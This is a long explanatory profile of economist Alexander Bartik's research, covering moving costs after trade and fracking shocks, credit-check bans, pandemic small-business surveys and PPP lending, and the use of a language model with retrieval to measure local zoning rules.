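# Alexander Bartik, economist of labor markets, housing and cash transfers

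## Training, posts and early research on workers and local shocks

Alexander W. Bartik is an economist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign who studies labor markets, cities and cash transfers. Much of his research is about what happens to people on low and middle wages when trade policy, technology, the law or their own income changes. He is widely cited for an economist with a fairly short list of publications. In June 2026, his profile on CitEc, a service that counts citations in economics, listed four articles and 14 papers and showed 991 citations. RePEc, the main index of economics research, places him in the top 5 percent of authors on two citation measures that give more weight to recent work. Some of the interest in his work comes from its subjects. He co-wrote surveys of small businesses in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and he is a principal investigator of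 the OpenResearch study, a large American trial of guaranteed income.

Bartik graduated from Yale College in 2008. According to his profiles at the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute and at Equitable Growth, a Washington research funder, he then did policy research at the Brookings Institution's Hamilton Project, an economic policy group, and managed randomized trials at Innovations for Poverty Action, a nonprofit that evaluates anti-poverty programs. Randomized trials assign people to a treatment or control group by lot so that researchers can attribute later differences to the treatment. He received a PhD in economics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2017, with David Autor, Amy Finkelstein and Michael Greenstone as advisers.

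Bartik is an assistant professor at the University of Illinois, according to his university page, *Alexander Wickman Bartik*. The page lists publications up to 2026, including a study with Evan Mast of Black Americans' movement to the suburbs. He is also a research affiliate of the University of Chicago's Poverty Lab and, according to J-PAL's *Alex Bartik*, an affiliated professor of J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized trials on poverty. At Illinois he is a faculty affiliate of the AImpact Center, which studies how artificial intelligence and digital technologies affect society. According to the center's profile, *Alexander Bartik*, much of his research involves collecting new data through field experiments, surveys and new ways of measuring.

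The MIT thesis, *Essays on the economics of labor markets* (2017), has three chapters, on shocks from trade, regulation and technology. Each chapter became a separate paper about who gains and who loses. Two terms recur. A local labor market is an area where most people both live and work, so a change in demand for labor affects the whole area. A labor demand shock occurs when something external, such as import competition or a drilling boom, changes how many workers local employers want.

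### Who bears a local shock

After 2000, the median real weekly wage of full-time American workers without a college degree fell by roughly 3 percent. These workers' real wages rose by over 10 percent in the best local labor markets and fell by more than 7 percent in the worst. In *Moving Costs and Worker Adjustment to Changes in Labor Demand* (2018), Bartik asks why workers did not close these gaps by moving.

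In the standard model, which goes back to the economists Sherwin Rosen and Jennifer Roback, they would. People leave a place where demand has dropped, wages there recover somewhat, wages elsewhere slip, and the process stops only when nobody can do better by moving. Everyone with the same skills loses a little, wherever they started. Moving costs change this prediction. The term covers whatever keeps workers from switching to a better-paid place, industry or occupation: the rental truck, but also distance from family, the time it takes to retrain, or plain ignorance of what jobs exist elsewhere. In Bartik's simplest version of the model, a worker picks the place and sector with the highest value of

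v = ln w − β ln r − c(place) − c(sector)

where w is the wage, r is rent and β is the share of income that goes on housing. The worker pays the cost c(place) only on leaving the original place, and c(sector) only on leaving the original sector. If both costs are zero, a shock hurts all similar workers equally. If only places are costly to leave, the loss falls on everyone in the affected town, whatever their trade. If only sectors are costly to leave, it falls on everyone in the affected sector, whatever their town. With both, it settles on workers who were in the wrong sector and the wrong town. The pattern of losses therefore reveals which costs matter.

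Interpreting that pattern requires data that follow individuals. Average pay in a town can fall because everybody earns less or because better-paid people have left, and a survey of current residents cannot distinguish the two. Bartik linked people's answers to the 2000 Census long form, which went to one in six housing units, with their answers to the 2010–2014 American Community Survey, a smaller annual Census Bureau survey. He kept workers without a college degree who were aged 25 to 50 and working full-time in 2000. He reweighted the linked group because it had higher incomes and a smaller share of Black and Hispanic people than the Census as a whole. He used commuting zones, which are clusters of counties, as local labor markets.

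Bartik used trade with China as a negative shock. Until 2000, Congress voted each year on whether Chinese goods would keep their low tariffs, and this uncertainty gave some protection to industries whose tariffs would have jumped after a "no" vote. Permanent Normal Trade Relations, granted in 2000, ended the annual vote. The economists Justin Pierce and Peter Schott had measured each industry's exposure as the gap between the two tariff rates, and Bartik averaged this gap over the workers in each commuting zone. Measures like this, which combine a place's industry mix with a national measure that varies by industry, are closely related to the "Bartik instrument", a standard tool in labor economics named after another economist, Timothy J. Bartik.

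The positive shock was hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, in which drillers force water, sand and chemicals into shale at high pressure to release oil and gas. Bartik counted a commuting zone as exposed if it contained land in the top half of its shale formation for potential production and fracking in that formation had begun by 2010. The boom matters for the argument because a laid-off factory worker may earn less for reasons unrelated to mobility, such as lasting damage from unemployment, skills that have lost their value, or a fall in house prices that traps an owner. These reasons would not explain why residents of a booming area pull ahead of similar people elsewhere.

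The test compares people of the same sex, age group and region by where they lived in 2000, whether or not they later moved. Without moving costs, workers from different zones should fare alike. Instead, workers from a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure to China lost 4.4 percent of annual earnings relative to workers from a zone at the 25th percentile, while workers from fracking zones gained 6.7 percent. Employment in China-exposed zones was already declining slightly before 2001, which could have exaggerated the first result, but controlling for earlier employment growth barely changed either estimate.

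Few people moved in response to either shock. About 19 percent of these workers left their commuting zone in any case over the roughly ten years of data, and the China shock raised that share by at most 0.4 percentage points across Bartik's specifications. Fracking brought in few newcomers but led some residents to stay.

Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure cut manufacturing employment by 7.4 percent and left other employment almost unchanged, but people who had worked outside manufacturing in 2000 lost about as much in earnings as those who had worked in it. Earnings losses depended far more on occupation than on industry. Bartik ranked jobs by how much they require physical strength and dexterity relative to thinking and dealing with people. Workers from the most physical third of jobs lost roughly two and a half times as much as those from the least physical third,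 whose earnings still fell by 1.9 percent. Fracking raised earnings by 8.5 percent for the most physical jobs and 4 percent for the least, with nearly equal gains inside and outside the industries tied to oil and gas. Bartik interprets these results as a change in the local price of a type of skill. He concedes that suppliers and shops outside the affected industry may also have cut jobs directly, which would make this interpretation less certain.

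Later work on different data supports the finding on fracking. Han, Winters and Betz (2026), in *Do Prior Residents Benefit from Energy Booms?*, grouped people by county of birth so that newcomers and long-distance commuters could not distort the comparison. People born in rural fracking counties earned more during the boom and kept part of that gain through the later downturn. They were also more likely to have a job during the boom, but most of that advantage disappeared in the downturn.

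Bartik first calculates a lower bound on the moving costs that could explain so little movement. He assumes that an earnings gap shrinks by a fifth each year and that workers discount the future at 3 percent, which makes a dollar of extra annual pay today worth about $4.11 over ten years. Anyone who stays despite the gap must face a moving cost at least as large as the total earnings they forgo, which is about $9,700 using the China shock and $16,200 using fracking. He then fits a full model of how workers choose a place, sector and occupation, which gives much higher estimates. For men aged 25 to 30, it puts the cost of changing location at over $600,000 and the cost of changing sector or occupation at around $150,000.

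The figure is the cost of moving to an arbitrary place, and most of it presumably reflects lost ties to family and friends. People who do move face a lower cost because they choose somewhere they have a reason to like. For long-term residents, the cost of moving to the next-best place is about a fifth as large. In simulations, halving all moving costs would have reduced the local effect of the China shock by 35 percent, while a $10,000 relocation subsidy, about the size of actual proposals, would have barely changed it.

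The model's main weakness is that it counts both barriers to moving and a preference for home as costs, so it cannot distinguish workers who are stuck from those who want to stay. This may not matter much for predicting who will move, but it matters a great deal for policy. Paying contented people to leave does them little good, whereas helping people who lack information or savings might do a lot.

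### What a drilling boom is worth to a place

Fracking brings higher earnings, but also trucks, noise and pollution. Some places have embraced the industry, while others, including New York, have banned it. In *The local economic and welfare consequences of hydraulic fracturing* (2019), Bartik, Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Christopher Knittel tried to combine the benefits and harms into a single estimate.

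Earlier studies had mostly compared areas over shale with areas without it, which differ in many other ways. The four authors instead compared counties over the same shale formation. Rock varies in thickness, depth and thermal maturity (how far heat has turned its organic matter into oil and gas), and the consulting company Rystad Energy combines such features into a score for how promising a site is. Bartik, Currie and colleagues explain in 2018 slides on the project that they gave each county the score of its best land, because the best deposits drive production more than the average ones, and then sorted each formation's counties into quartiles. Because fracking reached different formations in different years, they could also make comparisons over time.

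After three years, the promising counties were producing an additional $400 million of oil and gas a year, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Weighing the impacts of fracking* (2019). Total income rose by 3.3 to 6.1 percent, employment by 3.7 to 5.5 percent, salaries by 5.4 to 11 percent and house prices by 5.7 percent. According to the 2018 slides, local government revenues rose by 15.5 percent and spending by 12.9 percent. Spending on public safety rose by 20 percent, while spending on education and health did not rise.

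To value the damage, Bartik and his co-authors had to put a price on things that nobody sells, such as quiet, clean air and safe streets, which economists call amenities. Their method assumes that people move toward places that offer a better life overall. If wages jump and fewer people arrive than the increase would normally attract, something else about the place must have become worse, and the size of the shortfall indicates by how much. They estimated the loss of amenities at roughly $1,400 per household a year. Subtracting it from the gains left a net benefit of about $2,500 per household a year, or 4.9 percent of household income. Bartik told the association that the benefit "is much smaller than it would have been" without the harm to quality of life.

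This is in tension with the moving-costs paper, where Bartik takes a weak migration response as evidence of high moving costs and assumes, for his back-of-the-envelope floor, that amenities did not change. In the fracking paper, a weak response is evidence that amenities got worse, given an assumption from other research about how strongly people are attached to places. Moving costs and worse amenities can both limit migration, but the share attributed to each depends on that assumption, because a smaller decline in amenities is enough to explain why so few people came if attachment is stronger. The net figure also changed between versions. It was $1,300 to $1,900 a year in the thesis and $1,200 to $1,900 in the 2018 slides, both well below the published $2,500.

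The net benefit also varied widely across ten shale regions, from more than $10,000 per household to roughly nothing, and was highest in parts of North Dakota and Montana. Within a county, according to the slides, renters outside the labor force fare especially badly because they face higher rents without earning a higher wage. Homeowners who don't own the mineral rights under their land get the truck traffic but no royalties.

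More fundamentally, the method can only price harm that people know about. House prices and migration reflect what households believe, so if the pollution turns out to be worse than they think, the true benefit is smaller. There was reason for concern, because Currie, Greenstone and Katherine Meckel had found effects on infant health in homes within two kilometers of a fracking site. The calculation also covers only local effects and leaves out any contribution to climate change.

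### Taking information away from employers

The regulation in Bartik's thesis restricts employers' use of credit reports in hiring. According to industry surveys cited in *"No More Credit Score"*, a paper on the Boston Fed's website, 47 percent of American employers look at applicants' credit reports. Critics objected that the practice penalizes minority applicants, who have poorer credit on average. Washington State restricted it in 2007, and other states followed. In *Deleting a Signal*, Bartik and Nelson (2025) conclude that the bans hurt Black job-seekers.

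The working-paper version of *Deleting a Signal* argues that the effect of removing information about job applicants depends on the information's relative precision, and not necessarily on group averages. An employer who can't easily observe an applicant's ability combines a general expectation about applicants with signals about this one, such as an interview, a résumé or a credit report. The more precise a signal is, the more it changes the employer's opinion. If interviews are noisier for Black applicants than for white ones, a strong Black candidate has more trouble standing out in an interview, and a credit report does more to set that candidate apart, even if it is equally informative for everybody. Without the report, the employer relies more on the general expectation.

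Suppose, for illustration, that ability has a variance of 1 across applicants and that the interview has a noise variance of 1 for white applicants. Bartik and Nelson estimate that the standard deviation of the noise in other screening tools is around 60 percent higher for Black applicants, which makes their noise variance 1.6², or 2.56. After the interview, the employer's remaining uncertainty about ability is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50 for a white applicant and 1/(1 + 1/2.56) = 0.72 for a Black applicant. Adding a credit report with a noise variance of 1 for both lowers these figures to 0.33 and 0.42, so the report removes 0.17 of uncertainty for the white applicant and 0.30 for the Black applicant. If employers hire only people they are fairly confident about, Black applicants lose more when a law bars the use of credit reports.

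Bartik and Nelson estimated the bans' effects by comparing states that adopted them at different times and jobs that were and weren't covered. According to the abstract of an early version, posted in Public Citizen's *The racial effects of pre-employment credit screening*, they used the Current Population Survey, a government household survey that interviews the same people repeatedly, and aggregated state unemployment insurance records. In the published estimates, the bans lowered the job-finding rate of Black job-seekers by 3 percentage points and raised involuntary separations among Black new hires by 4 percentage points. The rise in separations fits the theory, since employers who choose with less information make more poor matches and end more of them.

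Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2017) studied the same wave of laws in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* and did not find this harm. They report that the bans raised the likelihood of finding a job by 25 percent among people who had had trouble meeting their expenses, and that the effect on minorities overall was statistically insignificant. The findings can both be true, because a ban may help applicants with damaged credit, of any race, while depriving Black applicants with sound credit of their best evidence, and "minorities overall" is a broader group than the one Bartik and Nelson examined. Still, the size of the 3-percentage-point effect calls for some caution, since another team could not detect it in a wider group. The evidence for the explanation is also less direct than the employment results, because Bartik and Nelson infer the noisiness of interviews from a model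 of hiring and did not observe the interviews.

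## Surveys of small businesses and workers in the 2020 pandemic

Bartik's research on trade and fracking used census records collected years after the shocks, but the pandemic left no time to wait for such data. New claims for unemployment benefits rose from 282,000 in the week ending March 14, 2020 to 3.28 million a week later, and Congress wrote a rescue package before most official statistics could show what was happening. Bartik and several groups of co-authors turned to faster sources, mainly online surveys of business owners and records from a company that sells time-clock software. The results are his most cited work. The EconPapers page *Details about Alexander W Bartik* lists more than 300 citations for the first small-business survey as a working paper and another 174 as a journal article.

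### The small-business survey

*The impact of COVID-19 on small business outcomes and expectations* (2020) reports a survey that asked owners what had happened to their businesses and what they expected next. Bartik wrote it with Marianne Bertrand of the University of Chicago, who has also advised OpenResearch, and Zoë Cullen, Edward Glaeser, Michael Luca and Christopher Stanton of Harvard. They reached owners through Alignable, an online network where 4.6 million small businesses in North America share advice and customer leads. Members who had just finished one of Alignable's regular short polls got an email inviting them to take a longer, unpaid survey. The survey drew 7,511 responses between March 27 and April 4, including 5,843 from people who ran businesses in the United States. They posted a first draft of the paper on April 10.

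About 43 percent of the businesses had closed temporarily, nearly all of them because of COVID-19. Employment had fallen 39 percent since the end of January, with full-time jobs down 32 percent and part-time jobs down 57 percent. Restaurants, bars and caterers had only 24 percent of their January staff, while professional services firms, whose employees could more easily work from home, still had 80 percent. Owners rated their problems on a scale from 1 to 100, giving 79 to lost demand, 57 to worries about employees' health and 35 to supply chains.

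Few owners had much cash in reserve. Bartik and colleagues divided each firm's cash by its usual monthly expenses to estimate how long it could pay its bills without new money. Suppose a café normally spends $20,000 a month, $12,000 of it on wages, and has $10,000 in the bank. With no sales, it can cover its usual costs for about two weeks. If the owner lays off the whole staff, costs drop to $8,000 a month and the same cash lasts more than five weeks. This helps explain why layoffs came so quickly. Among firms with monthly expenses above $10,000, the median had cash for roughly two weeks, like the café. The figures are approximate because owners chose from ranges and the survey did not ask about credit lines.

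Owners disagreed widely about how long the crisis would last, and half rated their confidence in their own forecast at 5 or less out of 10. Owners who expected a short crisis may have been more optimistic in general, so comparing them with those who expected a long one would reveal little about the effect of the crisis's length. Bartik and his coauthors therefore asked each owner to suppose that the disruption would last one, four or six months, chosen at random, and to say how likely the business was to be operating at the end of December.

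| Share expecting to be open in December 2020 | 1-month crisis | 4-month crisis | 6-month crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All businesses | 72% | 47% | 39% |
| Professional services | 79% | 64% | 55% |
| Retailers, except grocery | 68% | 35% | 34% |
| Restaurants, bars and catering | 74% | 29% | 19% |
| Personal services | 57% | 40% | 19% |

These percentages include only owners who chose "very likely" or "extremely likely". Under this harsh rule, an owner who answered "somewhat likely" counts as expecting to close. When owners gave their own forecasts, without assuming how long the crisis would last, more than 90 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that they would be open. The press reported the 38 percent who thought it unlikely or only somewhat likely. Barron's published the figure in May in *America's small businesses are in crisis* (2020) and described the economists as a team led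 by Bartik, although the paper credits all six authors with designing the research and writing it up.

The same rule affects the paper's most alarming estimate, that closures would destroy 32.7 million jobs if the crisis lasted four months. This number comes from multiplying the share of expected closures in each size class by the number of people such firms employed in 2017. Firms with 50 or more employees account for 14.6 million of the lost jobs but made up only a small part of the sample. Their projected loss is implausibly lower in a six-month crisis, at 12.5 million, than in a four-month one, which suggests that the total is very noisy.

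A second experiment tested interest in federal aid. The CARES Act, which became law on March 27, created the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), which offered small firms loans that the government would forgive if they spent the money mainly on payroll. A third of the owners read about a similar loan, and another third read about the same loan without forgiveness. With forgiveness, 72 percent said they would take the loan, compared with 59 percent without it. Before reading, 62 to 63 percent of owners in each group expected to be open in December. Afterwards, the share rose to 85 percent with forgiveness and 81 percent without.

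Part of that jump may come from asking people the same question again after giving them good news. The 4-point gap between the groups doesn't have this problem, because respondents were randomly assigned to read one offer or the other, and it is small relative to the cost of forgiveness to the government. Bartik and colleagues conclude that getting cash out quickly and simply may matter more than whether it comes as a grant or a loan. Chicago Booth's *US Small Businesses Have Little Cushion against Prolonged Disruptions* concludes that aid should be fast, generous and easy to get, but the experiment supports generosity less than it supports speed and ease of access.

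Among the 28 percent who would turn down the forgivable loan, 35 percent said they did not need the cash and 30 percent thought they would not qualify. Nearly 20 percent did not trust the government to forgive the debt, and more than 10 percent expected too much hassle. Bartik and his coauthors estimated total demand at $410 billion to $436 billion, but Congress had initially provided $349 billion. That money ran out on April 16, less than two weeks after applications opened.

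### Who was missing from the survey

To be in the sample, an owner had to join Alignable, keep answering its polls and then agree to a long survey. Only about one Alignable member in 600 took the survey, though these respondents were perhaps 10 to 15 percent of those answering the weekly polls at the time. Bartik and his coauthors compared their sample with the Census Bureau's 2017 figures for firms with fewer than 500 employees. The mix of sizes was similar, with 64 percent of the sample employing fewer than five people, compared with about 60 percent in the census data. Manufacturers and Illinois businesses were underrepresented. Reweighting the answers to match the census by size and region barely changed the results by industry.

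Reweighting cannot correct for anything the census does not record, such as how much trouble a business is in. Bartik and his coauthors therefore phoned 200 firms that had taken the survey and 200 that had answered Alignable's short poll but not the survey. About 42 percent of the first group said they were open, against 56 percent of the second. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap in groups of this size, so the survey probably drew in owners who had been hit harder. Other data suggest the same, since they show much smaller falls in employment than the survey's 39 percent. Payroll records from the processing company ADP showed a 27 percent fall at firms with fewer than 500 employees between mid-February and mid-April, and a survey by the Atlanta Fed, which included larger firms, showed a fall of roughly 10 percent.

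Data on permanent closures came later. Fairlie, Fossen and colleagues (2022), in *Were small businesses more likely to permanently close in the pandemic?*, used confidential records of every business that files sales taxes in California. Closure rates rose sharply in the first two quarters of 2020 and then fell back in the third. The early rise is consistent with what owners feared, but the later fall does not fit the pattern owners predicted in the survey, with closures mounting as the crisis continued. The comparison is an imperfect test of the owners' judgment because by then the government had spent hundreds of billions of dollars to keep firms open.

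### Banks and the Paycheck Protection Program

A PPP loan could be up to 2.5 times a firm's monthly payroll. The café in the example could have borrowed $30,000, enough to cover its usual costs for about six and a half weeks. The government guaranteed the loans, but owners applied through banks, which decided which applications to submit first. In *The Targeting and Impact of Paycheck Protection Program Loans to Small Businesses* (2020), Bartik, Cullen and colleagues ask whether the government should have made that choice itself. The team is the same as for the survey, except that Adi Sunderam of Harvard Business School replaces Bertrand.

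Their model weighs speed against control. Giving x dollars to a firm produces a public benefit of

e^α · x^γ

where α measures how much good money does at that particular firm and γ is less than 1, so each extra dollar does less than the one before. Banks put some weight on α but also care about other things, such as keeping a valuable customer. A government scheme would choose better but start later, when only a share δ of the firms is still alive. The authors prove that there is a cutoff survival rate above which waiting is worthwhile. In this model, the total benefit shrinks in proportion to δ^(1−γ). If γ is 0.5 and better targeting would raise the benefit of the same pot of money by 10 percent, waiting is better only if more than 83 percent of firms survive the delay. The case for using banks becomes stronger if firms benefit about equally, because it then matters little who gets the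 money.

To see how banks chose among applicants, Bartik and his coauthors surveyed Alignable members again in late April 2020, after the first round of money had run out. Of the 5,903 owners in the sample, 67 percent had tried to apply. Banks had secured approval for 24 percent of these applicants, and about half were still waiting. The firms in most distress were approved less often. Applicants with two weeks of cash or less had an approval rate below 20 percent, compared with 38 percent for those with at least three months. Knowing a loan officer raised the chance of approval by 6 percentage points, other things equal. The choice of bank mattered more. The four largest banks got 13 percent of their applications approved, compared with 33 percent at small banks. The researchers attribute most of this difference to backlogs, since the big banks left far more applications pending but did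 not reject many more.

Bartik and his coauthors also used these backlogs to estimate how much a loan raised firms' own ratings of their chance of survival. They compared customers of different banks, because a firm's choice of bank before the pandemic probably had little to do with how well the bank would handle PPP. Comparing firms with and without loans would exaggerate the benefit if stronger firms were more likely to get one. Citibank got more than 34 percent of its applicants approved and JPMorgan Chase fewer than 12 percent. Suppose Citibank's customers rated their chance of survival 3 points higher on average. If the two banks' customers were otherwise alike, the loans must explain the difference, and since Citibank's approval rate was 22 points higher, the effect of one loan would be 3 ÷ 0.22, or about 14 points. Economists call this an instrumental variables estimate. Bartik and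 his coauthors made the comparison across dozens of banks. They found that customers of different large banks had similar staff numbers, payrolls and fixed costs before the pandemic. Credit union customers differed, so the researchers repeated the analysis without them and got a less precise estimate of around 10 points.

Overall, a loan raised an owner's expected chance of being open in December by 9 to 22 percentage points. Bartik and colleagues had reported 14 to 30 points in their first version, in July 2020. The estimated effect on jobs was positive but very uncertain, ranging from under one to more than ten jobs per firm. Because the promise of money might make owners too optimistic, the researchers phoned firms in July to ask whether they were open. In a simpler comparison that controlled for firms' characteristics, those with loans were 13 points more likely to say they were open,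 slightly more than the 8-point difference in owners' forecasts.

Banks chose recipients somewhat better than a lottery would have. The authors estimate that the firms that got loans gained 4 percent more in expected survival and 25 percent more in employment than randomly chosen applicants would have. Because the effects varied only moderately between firms, the authors doubt that better targeting would have been worth a delay. They also became more confident in delegating to banks. The 2021 revision states that delegation "could still have been optimal", while the final version, *When Should Public Programs Be Privately Administered?* (Bartik, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), calls it "likely superior" to waiting.

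This conclusion depends on the finding that firms benefited about equally, which may partly result from the method. Bartik and his coauthors estimated each firm's benefit with LASSO, which shrinks estimated differences toward zero to avoid mistaking noise for a pattern. They acknowledge that the true differences may be larger, but argue that a government agency could not have seen them in advance either. Their measure of success also leaves out fairness, though they cite research by Robert Fairlie and Frank Fossen, who found that areas with more minority business owners received loans at a lower rate.

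Other studies were more critical of the program. Granja, Makridis and colleagues (2020) found in *Did the Paycheck Protection Program Hit the Target?* that some early money flowed to less affected regions, partly because of the role of banks. Autor, Cho and colleagues (2022) used ADP's records to study employment in *An Evaluation of the Paycheck Protection Program Using Administrative Payroll Microdata*. According to a Cato Institute summary of that work, a large share of the money appears to have gone to firms that would have kept their staff anyway. An earlier version of the paper put the cost at $224,000 per job saved, far above the $32,000 to $67,000 that Bartik and his co-authors estimate.

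Much of the gap probably comes from studying different firms. The high estimate is based on firms near the program's limit of 500 employees, many of which could borrow elsewhere, while the average firm in the Alignable survey had fewer than eight employees. PPP may have been good value for a hair salon but poor value for a company with several hundred staff. The studies also measured different outcomes. The payroll study covers only employment, but Dalton, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, argues that judging PPP properly requires an accurate count of closures (Dalton 2021).

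### Hourly workers and the move to remote work

Business owners can report on their own staff, but not on what happened to workers after a layoff. With Bertrand, Feng Lin, Jesse Rothstein and Matthew Unrath, Bartik used records from Homebase, a company whose software tracks the shifts of hourly workers. Homebase's data are updated daily, while most labor statistics arrive weeks late (Bartik, Bertrand and colleagues 2020, California Policy Lab website). *Measuring the Labor Market at the Onset of the COVID-19 Crisis* (Bartik, Bertrand and colleagues 2020), written for the Brookings Institution, dates nearly all of the fall in hourly employment to the two weeks from March 14 to 28. The small-business survey therefore began just as the collapse was ending. Low-wage services, especially shops, restaurants and hotels, accounted for most of the losses. In slides on the project, Rothstein, Bartik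 and colleagues (2020) calculate that the economy lost 60 percent more jobs in two months than in the entire Great Recession.

Shelter-in-place orders caused only a small share of the losses, according to Bartik and colleagues. This fits the survey, in which owners named lost demand as their biggest problem. Most laid-off workers expected their employers to call them back, and those who did were more likely to be rehired. The researchers found no evidence that generous unemployment benefits caused job losses or slowed rehiring, even though, as Skidmore notes in a summary for Brookings, a temporary $600 supplement gave many people more than they had earned at work.

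States that received more PPP loans had milder declines and faster recoveries. The loans may have helped, but the finding by Granja and colleagues suggests another explanation. If early loans went to places that the pandemic had hit less hard, those places would have done better even without the loans.

Some jobs survived because people could do them at home. For *The Rise of Remote Work* (2025), Bartik, Cullen and colleagues surveyed small-business owners and employees. Remote work spread quickly in the jobs that economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman had classed as suitable for it based on the tasks involved. Both owners and workers expected it to last. In early 2020, 70 percent of owners reported that remote work had lowered productivity, but by 2021 the median owner thought it had raised productivity.

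Employees differed widely in how much they valued working from home. Bartik and colleagues found that 21 percent would take a pay cut of more than 10 percent to keep doing it, while the median worker in a suitable job would give up no pay. The productivity results are owners' impressions, not measurements of output, and a later survey was less favorable to home working. *Tapping Business and Household Surveys to Sharpen Our View*, based on responses from American firms between November 2024 and January 2025, reports that the most common opinion was that people are about equally productive at home and on site. Two percent of firms considered home working more productive, and 7 percent considered it less productive.

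## Measuring housing rules with language models

Bartik and two coauthors at New York University, Arpit Gupta and Daniel Milo, used a large language model to gather information on housing rules from the text of local laws. They call this approach generative regulatory measurement in *The Costs of Housing Regulation* (2026).

Zoning is the set of local rules about what owners may build on their land. Some rules divide a town into districts and specify whether each can have houses, apartments, shops or factories. Others, called bulk regulations, limit the size and spacing of buildings. They include height limits, frontage requirements (how much of a lot must border the street) and minimum lot sizes (the smallest lot on which someone may build a home). Zoning codes also specify who must approve a project. Most states leave zoning to local governments, and the United States has more than 19,000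 municipalities.

Researchers had two main ways to find out what the rules were. The Wharton index, the best-known national measure, comes from a survey of local officials. The 2018 survey went to 10,949 municipalities and got 2,825 responses, and officials don't always describe their rules correctly. The Pioneer Institute in Massachusetts had researchers read the codes of 187 municipalities around Boston, which gave much better detail but took too much work to repeat nationwide. In *Measuring Housing Regulations at Scale*, a post on the newsletter arpitrage, Gupta describes the aim as combining the detail of the Boston study with the reach of the survey.

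### From a municipal code to a number

In fall 2023 the team downloaded codes from three companies that publish them online. Many were far too long for a language model to process at once. New York City's code runs to roughly 13 million words, while GPT-4 Turbo, the OpenAI model behind the main results, could process about 96,000. Models also become less accurate as the text gets longer. The team therefore used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds the relevant passages and gives the model only those.

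Take the question "What is the lowest residential minimum lot size?" The researchers cut each code into passages of roughly 40 to 750 words, following its own sections. An embedding model then turned each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. It did the same for the question. A program scored each passage p against the question q by the cosine of the angle between them:

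similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Real vectors are very long, but two numbers can illustrate the scoring. If the question has the vector (3, 4) and a rule about lot area has the vector (4, 3), the rule scores 24/25, or 0.96. A rule about dog licenses with the vector (4, −3) scores 0. A slower but more accurate model then re-ranked the 50 highest-scoring passages, and GPT-4 Turbo received the top ones, up to about 3,000 words in total.

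GPT-4 Turbo had instructions to reason step by step, cite evidence from the passages and finish with a table of each district's minimum lot size and its unit. If a town requires 6,000 square feet in one district and half an acre in another, its lowest minimum is 6,000 square feet and its highest is 21,780 square feet.

The model cites evidence for its answer, which lets a person check it. When the researchers asked whether Arlington, Massachusetts, had any requirements or incentives for affordable homes, the model cited section 11.08 of the town's code, which requires 15 percent of the units in certain projects of six or more homes to be affordable.

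With these steps alone and the Pioneer Institute's original wording, GPT-4 Turbo got only 83.5 percent of yes-or-no questions right. The researchers then simplified the wording, wrote background notes on how to treat awkward cases and split hard questions into stages. To find the longest frontage requirement, for example, the model first listed the districts that allow single-family houses, because codes often define the districts in one section and give their frontage requirements in another. The notes helped most with yes-or-no questions and the stages with numerical ones.

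Retrieval helped even with a model that could process the Massachusetts codes in full. Google's Gemini Flash 1.5 answered "I don't know" to 38.7 percent of numerical questions when given the full text and to 12.9 percent when given only the retrieved passages.

### How accurate and how complete the data are

The team developed the method on some of the Pioneer Institute's towns and tested it on 30 others. GPT-4 Turbo got 96 percent of the yes-or-no questions right. Across only three numerical questions, its answers had an average correlation of 0.87 with the human ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.98 for the number of zoning districts and 0.92 for the lowest minimum lot size, but 0.70 for the longest frontage, so the frontage data are much noisier than one would expect from the average.

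The model got 12 of 327 yes-or-no answers wrong, with six false yeses and six false noes. It usually had the right passage but misread it, most often on questions about townhouses and limits on the pace of building.

The Pioneer Institute's answers dated from 2004, so a law student reviewed the yes-or-no questions where the model's answers differed. The team then corrected outdated answers and dropped ambiguous cases. This was reasonable, but it favors the model a little. Reviewing only disagreements can turn an apparent error into a correct answer, but it misses any mistake the model shared with the Pioneer Institute.

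The model was somewhat less accurate in 30 randomly chosen California municipalities, where it got 89 percent of the unambiguous cases right for both lot size and frontage. When Bartik and colleagues checked the model and the Wharton survey against map data from the state of Massachusetts, the model put a town's highest minimum lot size in the right range 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the survey.

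Repeating the exercise does not give exactly the same dataset. In a test on two of the questions, at least 5 percent of paired answers differed between runs, even with the model's randomness set as low as possible. GPT-4 Turbo was already old by the 2026 version, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but someone would still have to decide how to classify the awkward cases. The researchers estimate that their method becomes cheaper than paying lawyers once a study covers about 300 municipalities.

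The finished dataset has answers to 20 questions for over 5,800 municipalities, more than twice as many as the Wharton survey. The team's codes cover 63 percent of people who live under a municipal or township government. About 76 percent of Americans do, so this is a little under half of the population. Large places are overrepresented, and the sample includes 6 percent of townships, with almost none in the Midwest.

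The data omit unincorporated areas, which have no municipal zoning code. In an earlier version of the paper, Bartik, Gupta and Milo (2024) calculated that these areas had 23 percent of the population but 42 percent of the growth in housing units between 2000 and 2020. They also acknowledged that a code does not show which rules officials enforce or which legal projects a zoning board never approves. Because the data come from a single date, they cannot show what happens when a town changes its rules.

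### Two kinds of strict zoning

The new data don't fit well on the single scale, from lax to strict, that earlier studies mostly used to rank places. The average correlation between two rules, ignoring its sign, is only 0.08, so a town that is strict in one respect may be lenient in another. Bartik and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds combinations of variables that tend to rise and fall together, and their tests pointed to two main combinations.

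One pattern of regulation consists largely of requirements or incentives for affordable homes, provisions for age-restricted housing, and a large number of zoning districts. It is most common where prices are high and builders are busy. Bartik and his coauthors interpret it as value capture, meaning that a town lets developers build but takes a share of the profit for public purposes. Arlington's 15 percent rule works like a tax, except that developers provide cheaper apartments instead of money. About 24 percent of municipalities in the dataset have some affordable housing requirement or incentive, but they contain about half of its population. These rules are more common in counties with good weather, many shops and restaurants, and plenty of jobs, which supports the idea that towns demand more from developers where more people want to live.

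The other combination, which the authors call exclusionary zoning, includes large minimum lots, long frontages and bans on apartments and townhouses. It is associated with high prices but little building. A lot-size rule can exclude people by raising the cost of the land under each house. If land costs $400,000 an acre and the minimum lot is 5,000 square feet, a builder can fit eight houses on an acre, ignoring roads, and the land for each costs $50,000. With a half-acre minimum, the builder can fit only two, and the land for each costs $200,000.

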